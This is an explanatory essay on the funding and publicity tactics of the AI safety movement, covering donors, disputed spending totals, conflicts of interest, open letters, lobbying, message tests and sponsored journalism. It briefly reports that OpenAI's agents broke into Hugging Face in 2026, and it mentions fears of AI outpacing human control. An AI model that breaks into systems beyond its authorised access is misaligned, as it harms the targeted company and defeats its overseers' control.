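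The grants the funder highlights are mostly for research. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment. The funder's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to interest top mathematicians in AI safety. The four sums total more than $300 million. None is for publicity in the ordinary sense, although journalists and campaigners use Epoch's figures.

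Such grants can lead to work inside AI companies. Redwood received an earlier one, of $36.6 million, in November 2025. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood and METR to investigate, and Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger justified paying for this kind of work by saying that governments move too slowly and "you don't necessarily want [the companies] regulating themselves".

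Coefficient also funds causes unrelated to AI. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writings shaped effective altruism, told the Associated Press in *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement* that AI safety was one part of the movement but, in his view, not the majority of it. Coefficient's budget is partly consistent with his view. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced that Coefficient would give $4.5 billion over three years to global health programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. But GiveWell's share for 2026 is $1 billion, about the same as Coefficient expected to commit to AI that year, so AI is no longer a minor part of its giving.

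FLI is closer to what critics have in mind. It makes grants, but it also runs its own public campaigns, including the 2023 letter. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others founded it in 2014. Moskovitz and Tuna gave it $1 million about a decade ago, but its wealth comes mainly from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave it a huge quantity of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, in 2021.

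The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes mostly Tallinn's money. It asks a panel of recommenders how much good each additional sum would do for each applicant's work, and software turns their answers into proposed grants. The method favours an applicant that one recommender finds exciting over one that they all find acceptable, so unpopular ideas can get funded. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender three times, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he put in well over the required hours and still had "no way to do a serious investigation" of every promising applicant, so he had to use rules of thumb. In a small field, relying on them probably helps people the recommenders already know of.

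### Adding up the money

The most widely quoted totals come from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture and critic of the movement who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*. Her totals depend heavily on what she includes. In a post copied into *Test Information Space*, an online collection of links, she explained that two earlier summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had left out $665 million belonging to FLI. Including it raised the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

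Her October 2026 estimate is about $2.879 billion, including about $2.034 billion from Coefficient Giving. It combines past grants, transfers between organisations, recommendations and projections. If a donor gives $10 million to an intermediary and the intermediary passes it to a research group, a list that counts both payments shows $20 million, but the research group has only $10 million to spend. A recommended grant may never be paid, and a projection is a guess.

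Coefficient's own figures suggest that $2.034 billion is the right order of magnitude. Its commitments for 2024 and 2025, plus the $1 billion it expected for 2026, come to roughly $1.5 billion, and that excludes grants from earlier years and separate policy work. But about half of the $2.034 billion would then be commitments for 2026 alone, some of which pay for work until 2029. This matters for the donor-network charge because money committed in 2026 can't have produced the alarm of 2023.

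That leaves about $845 million for everyone else. If this includes all of FLI's $665 million, only $180 million can have come from Tallinn, the fund that Sam Bankman-Fried ran before FTX collapsed, and all the smaller donors. FLI's figure is also the value of a gift it received, not the amount it has spent on persuasion. And the total covers only one side of a political dispute, so it leaves out what the AI industry spends on the other.

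The large research grants alone make the $2.879 billion total far too high as an estimate of a publicity budget. Campaigns, advertising and grants to journalists and online creators could clearly be called publicity, while Redwood's experiments could not. Training is harder to classify, since a course may produce a researcher who never speaks to reporters or an advocate who spends most of their time doing so. Calculating publicity's exact share would require sorting thousands of grants by what the recipients did with them.

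Other estimates are much less careful. A report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, claimed that a network with Coefficient at its centre had already spent $5.9 billion on "doomerism" and had $37.8 billion more in pledges. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, which quotes the New York Post's article on the report, calls the article deceptive. The Post put donations to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations at $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion. Coefficient has given away about $7 billion in its history, and global health has received the largest share of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving, so the $5.9 billion figure is hard to reach without counting grants unrelated to AI.

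### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks used Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Fortune (2025) reported his attack on what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex" that November, when he was trying to stop states from regulating AI. Weiss-Blatt had documented hundreds of groups that wanted strict rules or a moratorium, and traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried.

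The blogger Kevin Bass made a more elaborate version of the charge in September 2026, a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned. According to *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he claimed that the same circle of people raises the alarm and then receives the resulting budgets, powers and right to act as referee. Nearly 6 million people saw his post within about a day, partly because Yann LeCun shared it. Trump officials were by then attacking effective altruism by name. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) quotes a Department of War post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism". It also reports critics' view that the administration, which opposes AI regulation, was trying to discredit wider public worry by tying it to an unpopular movement.

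Sacks is largely right that the money is concentrated, but whether it manufactured the concern is a separate question. Two older works are relevant to that question because they describe how the money might influence what people think or what governments do.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical knowledge in government. Politico found that some fellows were already involved in negotiations over AI legislation. Outside bodies have long paid for staff in Congress, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a fellowship scheme since 1973. Congressional offices like such schemes because they have few experts and small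 budgets. But the scientific societies that sponsor those fellows have many different interests, while Open Philanthropy had a definite view about which AI risks deserved attention.

A donor-funded fellow can influence policy without taking orders from the donor. A busy senator who wants to know whether a bill should cover bias in hiring or the theft of a dangerous model will probably ask whoever in the office knows most about AI, and that may be the fellow. Of everything the donors pay for, fellowships may come closest to buying political influence. They are also the least like publicity, because they work through private conversations and depend on the fellow seeming impartial.

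In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied four places where people in the field build a community and produce knowledge: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these reinforce one another. A student might meet the arguments on a forum, get career advice from a group that accepts them, enter an essay competition that a sympathetic donor pays for, and eventually join an organisation with the same donor. Even without lying or bribery, people who find the arguments unconvincing leave early, and those who stay hear mostly from each other.

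The paper plausibly explains how a community could become too confident, but it can't show how much more confident the community's members are as a result, or whether they are wrong. Medical researchers also share teachers, journals and funders, but critics of a medical consensus still have to address the evidence from clinical trials. Safety researchers cannot run a trial of human extinction, so their peers' judgement carries more weight than it would in medicine.

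Even some of the scholarship about the donors comes from people who depend on their funding. Siméon Campos, who wrote the academic chapter *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* with Daniel Schiff, founded SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' safety practices. SaferAI's main funder is Tallinn, according to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*.

### Did the money produce the opinions?

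Advocates' usual answer to the donor-network charge is that funders look for people who already agree with them. The history supports this for the movement's founders. Yudkowsky was warning about AI before Moskovitz had a fortune to give away. Berger joined the organisation more than a decade ago to work on global health and has said that he was sceptical of its interest in AI, so at least one of the people who now control the money had to be persuaded first. (He was persuaded while working there, which a critic might think proves the opposite.)

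A donor who chooses recipients for their views can still distort a debate without changing what any recipient thinks. Suppose ten economists think a tax will cause a recession, ten think it won't, and a donor pays the first ten to write about it full time. All twenty remain sincere, but a newspaper reader will see far more forecasts of recession and may conclude that most economists expect one. Something similar could have happened with AI, although the companies that build it employ many more people, some of whom are paid to reassure the public.

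Coefficient also helps to start organisations. Its staff wrote that when they think an organisation should exist and doesn't, they "consider it part of our jobs to help create it". They have started a programme, Project Tailwind, to find founders for new AI safety organisations, and hope to attract employees of frontier laboratories. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Tsimerman's money came through 12 days after the first conversation. Coefficient says it has to hurry because powerful AI may arrive soon. A politician who hears the same warning from five organisations should count them as fewer than five independent opinions if none of them would exist without the same donor.

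Advocates can also point out that new causes often begin with one or two rich supporters. The Ford Foundation helped launch several of America's environmental law groups around 1970, and the conservative John M. Olin Foundation paid for much of the early work on applying economics to law. Both causes later found other funding and persuaded people who had never received a grant. This history makes the concentration of AI safety funding less suspicious, but that concentration has lasted more than a decade, and some people inside the movement want it to change. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* quotes the policy researcher Anton Leicht, who thinks AI safety should diversify its funding and its approach before a large amount of new money arrives from AI company employees.

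The research organisation FAR.AI is an example of what funding diversity currently looks like. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists among the organisation's principal supporters Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife. These funders make their decisions separately, and Schmidt is not usually counted as an effective altruist, but Moskovitz, Tallinn and Schmidt all invested in Anthropic in 2021.

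### Donors with shares in AI companies

Tallinn led that investment round, which raised $124 million. Forbes India's *Change agents* estimated in November 2025 that Moskovitz and Tuna's share of Anthropic was worth about $500 million. The couple had moved it into a non-profit vehicle early that year so that any large return would go to philanthropy. Tuna said the move was also meant to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The couple own no part of OpenAI.

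Calling Moskovitz a major shareholder in Anthropic would be misleading. He won't personally profit from the shares in the vehicle, and the stake was well under 1 per cent of the company, which investors had valued at $183 billion two months before Forbes made its estimate. Some conflict of interest remains, however, because the couple's philanthropy will have more to spend if Anthropic does well.

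Coefficient has since made a stricter rule for its own investments in AI companies. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), from October 2026 Coefficient will immediately give the foundation any shares it receives from such investments, to keep its policy work "credibly independent". The foundation buys mosquito nets and has no reason to favour one AI company over another.

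A donor with shares in Anthropic gains if customers choose it over OpenAI, or if the law hurts its rivals more than it hurts Anthropic. The same donor would lose money if governments banned the training of more powerful models, as MIRI wants. This conflict of interest gives such donors a reason to go easy on Anthropic and to prefer moderate rules. It gives them little reason to exaggerate the risk of extinction, unless the marketing charge is right and exaggeration helps the company.

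Organisations that evaluate AI companies are the most exposed to this problem. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* complains that Tallinn funds SaferAI, that an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board, and that SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest. It concedes that three downgrades suggest the ratings are "not simply friendly", but compares the arrangement to an early investor in a drug company paying for the institute that evaluates the drug. The comparison is reasonable, and a medical journal would expect the investor's role to be disclosed. Redwood's work on the Hugging Face attack raises a milder version of the problem. Redwood's main funders hold shares in OpenAI's closest rival, but OpenAI chose it for the work anyway.

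These conflicts could soon become much larger. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that sales of shares in Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Semafor describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to handle much of the new money. Berger told Semafor's editor that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Even if that is true now, he may have to turn down many people from Anthropic for it to stay true.

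TNW draws attention to a different danger, that outside scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on their share prices. If the shares collapse, the people who check the companies will lose their income just when the companies are most tempted to cut corners. The movement has been through something like this before. When FTX failed in 2022, Bankman-Fried's fund could not pay grants it had promised, and some recipients had to return money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* argues that Anthropic is safer because it has a real product and real revenue, and courts would not claw back donations of honestly earned shares. (Transformer has its own interest here, since Coefficient is its main funder.)

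Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz already have much of their wealth tied to AI. One of the people he consulted was less worried, because safety funding might matter much less if AI crashed. That seems right about the risk of superintelligence, but not about the risk from models that companies have already released, which would still need testing.

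### Public First Action and Leading the Future

The clearest example of an AI company paying for publicity about AI risk is Anthropic's political spending. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group led by two former members of Congress that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million in July, for a total of $40 million, and described the gift as one way of trying to "raise the salience of this urgent policy debate".

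Public First Action may spend Anthropic's money on public education and policy but not on influencing elections. It uses other donations for that. In *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, written before the July gift, Transformer calculated that the group had passed at least $5.5 million to three super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaign advertising. Super PACs have to name their donors, but Public First Action is a type of non-profit that American law allows to keep its donors secret, and it declined to identify them. Anthropic's gift can still help the group's election spending indirectly, because a group with $40 million for education can save its other donations for elections.

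Six people gave to the super PACs directly, so their names are public. They include Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, and another Anthropic researcher. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the most, $500,000. He told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending, and that one group in particular had motivated him.

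Leading the Future is a super PAC that opposes state AI laws and wants a lighter national standard. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. It said it had raised $125 million in 2025, roughly three times what Anthropic has given Public First Action. However, Public First Action's full income is unknown, and the two groups have different rules about what they can buy. Leading the Future does better on disclosure. Transformer, which is not sympathetic to the group, found that it named all its donors.

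Leading the Future's openness has limits, though. Brockman donates personally, so OpenAI can say it is staying out of the elections. Leading the Future also funds Build American AI, a non-profit that, like Public First Action, can hide its other donors. When the New York Post wrote about the Bull Moose Project's $5.9 billion figure, it quoted Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer, criticising "doomerism".

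Public First Action's secrecy makes the regulatory-capture charge harder to test, because outsiders can't tell how much of its election money comes from people with shares in Anthropic. Anthropic itself has publicly asked for compulsory testing, independent evaluation, civil penalties and a way for governments to slow or block the release of dangerous models, all of which would apply to its own products. But it also wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and action against companies that train their models on the output of American ones. Those measures would fall mainly on its Chinese competitors.

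## How do advocacy organisations bring extinction risk to public attention?

Some donor-funded groups openly seek publicity. MIRI is the clearest case, because it was a research institute for most of its history and publicly explained why it changed course. In early 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that researchers were very unlikely to make progress on alignment quickly enough to prevent human extinction. But policymakers had been discussing the danger much more since the release of ChatGPT, and he thought governments had become more likely to act. MIRI would therefore seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, and would probably put policy and communications ahead of research. One reader replied that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical work.

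MIRI was already addressing the general public in 2023, when Yudkowsky gave a TED talk and called for a shutdown of AI development in TIME magazine. It formalised this approach in a communications strategy published in 2024. Gretta Duleba, then its communications manager, wrote that "We do not want to shift the Overton window, we want to shatter it." (The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can support without looking extreme.) Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic. She refused, partly because other organisations were already offering a diluted message. She claimed that many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. She also thought that audiences notice when someone is manipulating them, and that only the full message would persuade governments to do anything as drastic as a shutdown. She accepted that this might lose MIRI some invitations.

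Duleba's plan combined lasting material such as books and websites, which she called "rock", with interviews and social media posts that follow the news, which she called "wave". Someone might hear about MIRI on a talk show, look up its website, start following it online, and then see regular reminders. She described these as fairly standard communications tactics.

To carry out the plan, MIRI's two-person communications team hired three more people between February and April, and its press office arranged interviews and spoke to documentary makers (Howe, *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*). The team disagreed about its audience. Senior staff knew how clever people misunderstand MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had experience explaining difficult subjects to more ordinary audiences, and each group doubted the other's approach. MIRI began testing messages to settle such questions.

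MIRI therefore openly uses a publicist's methods. Unlike a typical publicist, though, it refuses to change its central claim to please its audience, and Duleba wanted writers who "know how to restrict themselves to valid arguments". That is MIRI's description of itself, and people who sincerely try to use only valid arguments can still be wrong. But an organisation that cared only about attention and approval would probably have taken the advice to be more diplomatic.

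The strategy also promised "a short, powerful book for general audiences", with a detailed online reference for readers who wanted more. Yudkowsky and Soares published the book in September 2025 and called it *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so that people who never opened it would still learn its conclusion. The title expresses far more certainty than the typical expert did in Grace's 2016 survey. They asked supporters to order copies before publication, because early orders count towards the first week's sales and help a book onto the bestseller lists. It reached the *New York Times* list. A new book also gives journalists a reason to interview its authors on a particular date, even when they have been making the same argument for twenty years.

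### Four open letters

Open letters attract press coverage because of their signatories. A journalist who would not report one researcher's opinion of AI may well report that hundreds of scientists and executives share it. The four letters that have drawn the most attention asked for different things.

| Letter | Organiser | Signatories | Request | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute (FLI) | More than 30,000, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Laboratories went on training more powerful models |
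| Statement on AI risk, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Hundreds of researchers, executives and public figures, including Altman, Amodei, Hinton and Bengio | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Headlines around the world, but no specific policy for governments to accept or reject |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | FLI | More than 50,000, from the left and the right | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | No major government adopted the ban |
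| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Employees of AI companies, with help from the non-profits Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards | 1,134 employees on the first day | US support for an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and state lawmakers called on laboratories to coordinate |

Anyone could check whether the demand in FLI's 2023 letter was met, because the letter specified a length of time and a threshold. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety*, nobody adopted the suggestion, and current systems are substantially more powerful than the original GPT-4.

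Two months later, experts voiced their concern again, as the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) reported. This time they signed a 22-word sentence that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

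Its director, Dan Hendrycks, deliberately kept the statement short. In Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), he argued that a longer text can weaken the core message. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports that he told the *New York Times* that brevity would unite experts who might disagree on specifics.

Arithmetic supports him. Suppose that nine out of ten people agree with each of five claims, and that their views on each claim are independent of their views on the others. Then 90 per cent could sign a letter making one of the claims, but only 59 per cent could sign a letter making all five. Real opinions are not independent, so the loss would usually be smaller, but adding a claim can never increase the number of people who agree with the whole letter.

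The number of signatures is a poor measure of how well a short text works, because it also depends on whom the organisers invite. FLI's pause letter gathered far more names than the 22-word statement because the Center for AI Safety wanted experts and well-known people to sign its statement. FLI's own two letters make a fairer comparison. The shorter one, from 2025, drew more signatures, though the public had also had two more years to become interested in AI.

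A statement that requires no specific commitments can attract a wider variety of signatories. In May 2023, Sam Altman could sign a one-sentence statement about priorities without promising to stop anything at OpenAI. The other signatories included the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. When Fortune asked McKibben whether he was taking attention away from climate change, he replied that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time.

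FLI's 2025 statement went further by asking for a ban, but it did not commit signatories to a particular reason for wanting one. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, several religious leaders, and figures as different as Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The statement gained this political breadth but lost the support of the companies whose work the ban would have stopped, as neither Altman nor Amodei signed.

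### What a signature means

Some people who signed the 22-word statement about extinction did not expect or even fear extinction, although a reader who sees several hundred names under it will probably assume that they all did. Within days of signing, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He thought the risk was similar to those from pandemics and nuclear war, which are worth taking seriously but not panicking over, and he had read the statement that way. The *New York Times* and the BBC both put extinction in their headlines, and the coverage surprised him.

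Schneier's reading is a little strained, since the sentence mentions "the risk of extinction from AI". But he was not the only signatory with a broader view. In an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public (2023), Scott Niekum, who runs a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, discussed dangers ranging from current effects on minority groups to future catastrophe. Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI* quotes another signatory, who said the statement "sounds true" to people who disagree about how bad the problem is.

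The statement is therefore good evidence that many prominent people thought extinction deserved discussion, but weak evidence of how likely they thought it was. An organiser could find that out by asking each signatory for a probability, though the answers would be less newsworthy.

Pacing the Frontier was several paragraphs long and had the same problem. Its signatories warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that the resulting systems could improve faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to help develop "the technical and governance tools" to deliberately control how fast this happens. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and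 Meta*).

The open letter had 1,134 signatories after its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by early August, by Willison's count. In akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list made on the first day, 267 people signed anonymously, nearly a quarter of the total. Jacob Coxon, still at Anthropic, signed by name. One count, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the share of staff who had signed at 9.8 per cent for Anthropic, 3.3 per cent for OpenAI and 1.9 per cent for Google DeepMind. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. They also don't show that the remaining staff disagreed, as the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people.

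The signatories' comments on the letter's website show how little they had to agree on. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collects several. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately controlling the pace might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to work out the arrangements voluntarily before the government stepped in.

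Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the letter clause by clause. He was harshest about the words "To realize AI's potential", which he thought presented AI as a good thing that needed only a little extra care. He also found the phrase "emerging risks" ambiguous. He suspected that readers would take it to mean the kind of problem then in the news, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, while many signatories would have in mind future machines that copy and improve themselves until they displace humanity. Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorsed the letter, agreed that it was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but thought this was the right decision. He thought the organisers had come as close as possible to saying what they meant while still getting important people to sign.

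In 2023 ambiguity made a sceptic like Schneier look more frightened than he was, but in 2026, if Soares is right, it made some frightened people look calmer than they were. Only the 2023 case supports the criticism that such statements always exaggerate the signatories' fears.

The companies' involvement is another reason for caution. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the 2026 letter's language, and he had also discussed the need for a slower pace with the White House. OpenAI did not have to give up anything at the time to support a request for future tools. But the request invited governments to acquire powers they could later use against the companies, and politicians took up the idea quickly. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers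 behind three state AI safety laws asked the laboratories that September to work together, and argued that coordinated control of the pace was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Briefing legislators

ControlAI, a London campaign group whose backers include Jaan Tallinn, meets legislators in person because they may quickly forget a headline about an open letter. From late 2024 its staff wrote to members of the British Parliament to ask for meetings, and explained why some experts think advanced AI could cause human extinction. They then asked each member to support a short public statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful systems. ControlAI had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians by May 2025, and more than 100 supported its campaign by December.

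The briefings build on the earlier letters. ControlAI's statement begins by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chief executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority, a reference to the 22-word statement of May 2023. A legislator can't assess the technical argument in half an hour, but can see who has endorsed it. If it was unclear what the signatories meant in 2023, legislators may believe that they are joining a firmer consensus than the signatories expressed.

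A politician can support a statement with little effort or risk, and those who accept a meeting are probably more interested than those who ignore the email. The list is therefore best treated as a record of who was willing to be named. But it also helps ControlAI in a way that private lobbying would not, because each new group of supporters gives the press a story and gives colleagues a reason to take the next meeting.

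Public campaigning is a change for the AI safety movement. Transformer describes years in which researchers, executives and a few policymakers discussed AI safety behind closed doors, because publicity might start a race to build dangerous AI. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community's mistakes, the most common complaints were that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular.

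### What the message tests found

Extinction may be a poor subject for organisations seeking publicity. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The study tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States over two days in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

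This method, known as maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose among the four messages in each set, whereas someone rating 18 messages individually might give most of them eight out of ten. A theme scores zero when people pick its messages as best and worst equally often.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one wording to another. Existential risk came last overall, and was worst or second-worst for most demographic groups. It did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, where it came fourth out of six themes.

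Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three explanations. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and they engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. The researchers draw all three from work on other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of these effects for AI. However, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did change public opinion. They attribute this to viewers having seen pictures of Hiroshima, and to many remembering the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That suggests people can engage with the end of the world if they have something real to picture. The message tests took place nine months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so a repeat today might produce a different ranking.

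A low rank also doesn't mean that people are unconcerned. The paper cites several polls in which about 60 per cent of people worried about losing control of AI. In the Seismic Foundation's own survey of five countries, 57 per cent worried about AI's effect on jobs. Concern is similar, but the messages about jobs were much more compelling in the test.

Three messages are also too few to judge a theme. One message about mental health, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it pulled the average for all three down from zero. One clumsy sentence about extinction could have lowered that theme's average in a similar way. The test also did not measure whether anyone signed or wrote anything. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but seldom saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The most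 compelling message may therefore not lead to the most action.

The paper's authors have a stake in its conclusions, because it recommends the kind of work that communicators do. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and a third works for the campaign agency Blue State. But the authors also take existential risk seriously and want policies to reduce it, so they had no obvious reason to hope that messages about extinction would fail.

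### Exaggerating extinction or leaving it out

People often suspect advocates of exaggerating the risk of extinction because fear attracts attention. But if Trippenbach and colleagues are right, an advocate who wanted as many supporters as possible would hardly mention extinction. Both incentives can exist because attracting attention is different from winning support. The paper suggests that a stark message, such as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, may attract attention at first but then be dismissed by most people.

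An organisation that depends on journalists has to offer them something striking, and "extinction" was the word that reached the headlines in 2023. Its staff would be tempted to overstate the danger, or at least to leave an exaggerated headline uncorrected. An organisation that buys advertising has already paid for the viewer's attention, so its staff would be more tempted to leave extinction out and talk about whatever makes people want regulation.

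FLI's campaign Protect What's Human cost $8 million. Combs, in *Protect what's human*, reported on it in February 2026 and quoted from two of its 60-second advertisements. In one, a narrator wonders whether young Americans will still have the friendships, teachers and early romances that formed their parents, and adds that machines can't raise children and that "we should have a say". The other, about work, tells viewers that "our hands built America" and ends with "Protect what's human, regulate AI".

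None of the quoted lines mentions extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. Their two subjects, children and work, did best in the message tests of October 2025, though FLI may not have seen the results. Megan Garcia, who endorsed the campaign, sued Google and the chatbot company Character.ai after her son took his own life following long conversations with a chatbot. Her story gives viewers a person and an event to think about, which an argument about future machines cannot do.

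These two advertisements suggest that advertising pushed FLI away from exaggeration, although the sample is small and FLI may run others that are more explicit. FLI asked television viewers for unspecified regulation four months after it had asked the world to prohibit superintelligence. Duleba's complaint that other groups tell the public a diluted version of what they believe seems to apply here, although FLI does not hide its position on superintelligence and may also care about children for their own sake.

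When advertisements leave out extinction, a parent who supports FLI because of them may not know that the institute wants to ban a technology the parent has never heard of. The strategy could also fail to prevent catastrophes. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that everyday harms will prompt rules, such as safety tests before release and independent audits, that later help to prevent catastrophes. They admit that such campaigns might instead end with parental controls for chatbots, which would do nothing to stop a company from building superintelligence.

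## Do advocates pay journalists and online creators?

Donors who support AI safety work pay both journalists and online creators, though the money usually reaches journalists through an intermediary. Television viewers know that somebody has paid for an advertisement, but they are less likely to know that a donor covers a reporter's salary or has sponsored a science video. They also probably trust the reporter and the presenter more than they trust an advertiser. Critics therefore find these payments more troubling than a campaign like Protect What's Human.

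### The Tarbell Center

The best-known intermediary is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that Cillian Crosson founded in 2022. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, records about $26 million in income from 11 funders. Coefficient Giving supplied 89 per cent of it and Jaan Tallinn 8 per cent. FLI gave $150,000, less than 1 per cent.

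Tarbell runs a one-year fellowship for people who want to report on AI. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* describes three months of training followed by nine months in a newsroom. Hosts have included Bloomberg, *The Guardian*, NBC News, *TIME* and The Verge. Tarbell pays the fellows. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants*, puts the stipend at $60,000 to $80,000 for early-career fellows and $90,000 to $110,000 for senior fellows. There were seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

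Tarbell also gives grants for individual stories, pays for senior writers to spend time studying AI, and publishes Transformer, the magazine that reported on the Berkeley bootcamp for content creators. In October 2026 it announced a much larger programme, through which it intends to give newsrooms, media ventures and series at least $10 million by the end of 2027 (Roush 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). The first $480,000 will go to *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and NPR will receive another $250,000 separately (Abu-Fadel 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). A year earlier Tarbell had planned a pilot of $500,000.

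Tarbell openly wants to change what newsrooms cover. In an appeal for donations, Tarbell Center (2025) set a goal of supporting 10,000 stories by 2030, and hoped that reporters would treat AI with at least as much urgency as climate change. Most of the possible obstacles it listed were about money and staff, but one was journalists' scepticism that AI could transform society within 20 years or endanger it. By treating this scepticism as a problem, Tarbell takes a side on part of the dispute, even if it never tells reporters what to write. It also recruits among effective altruists. Tarbell Center's *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, a notice on their main web forum, said that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals".

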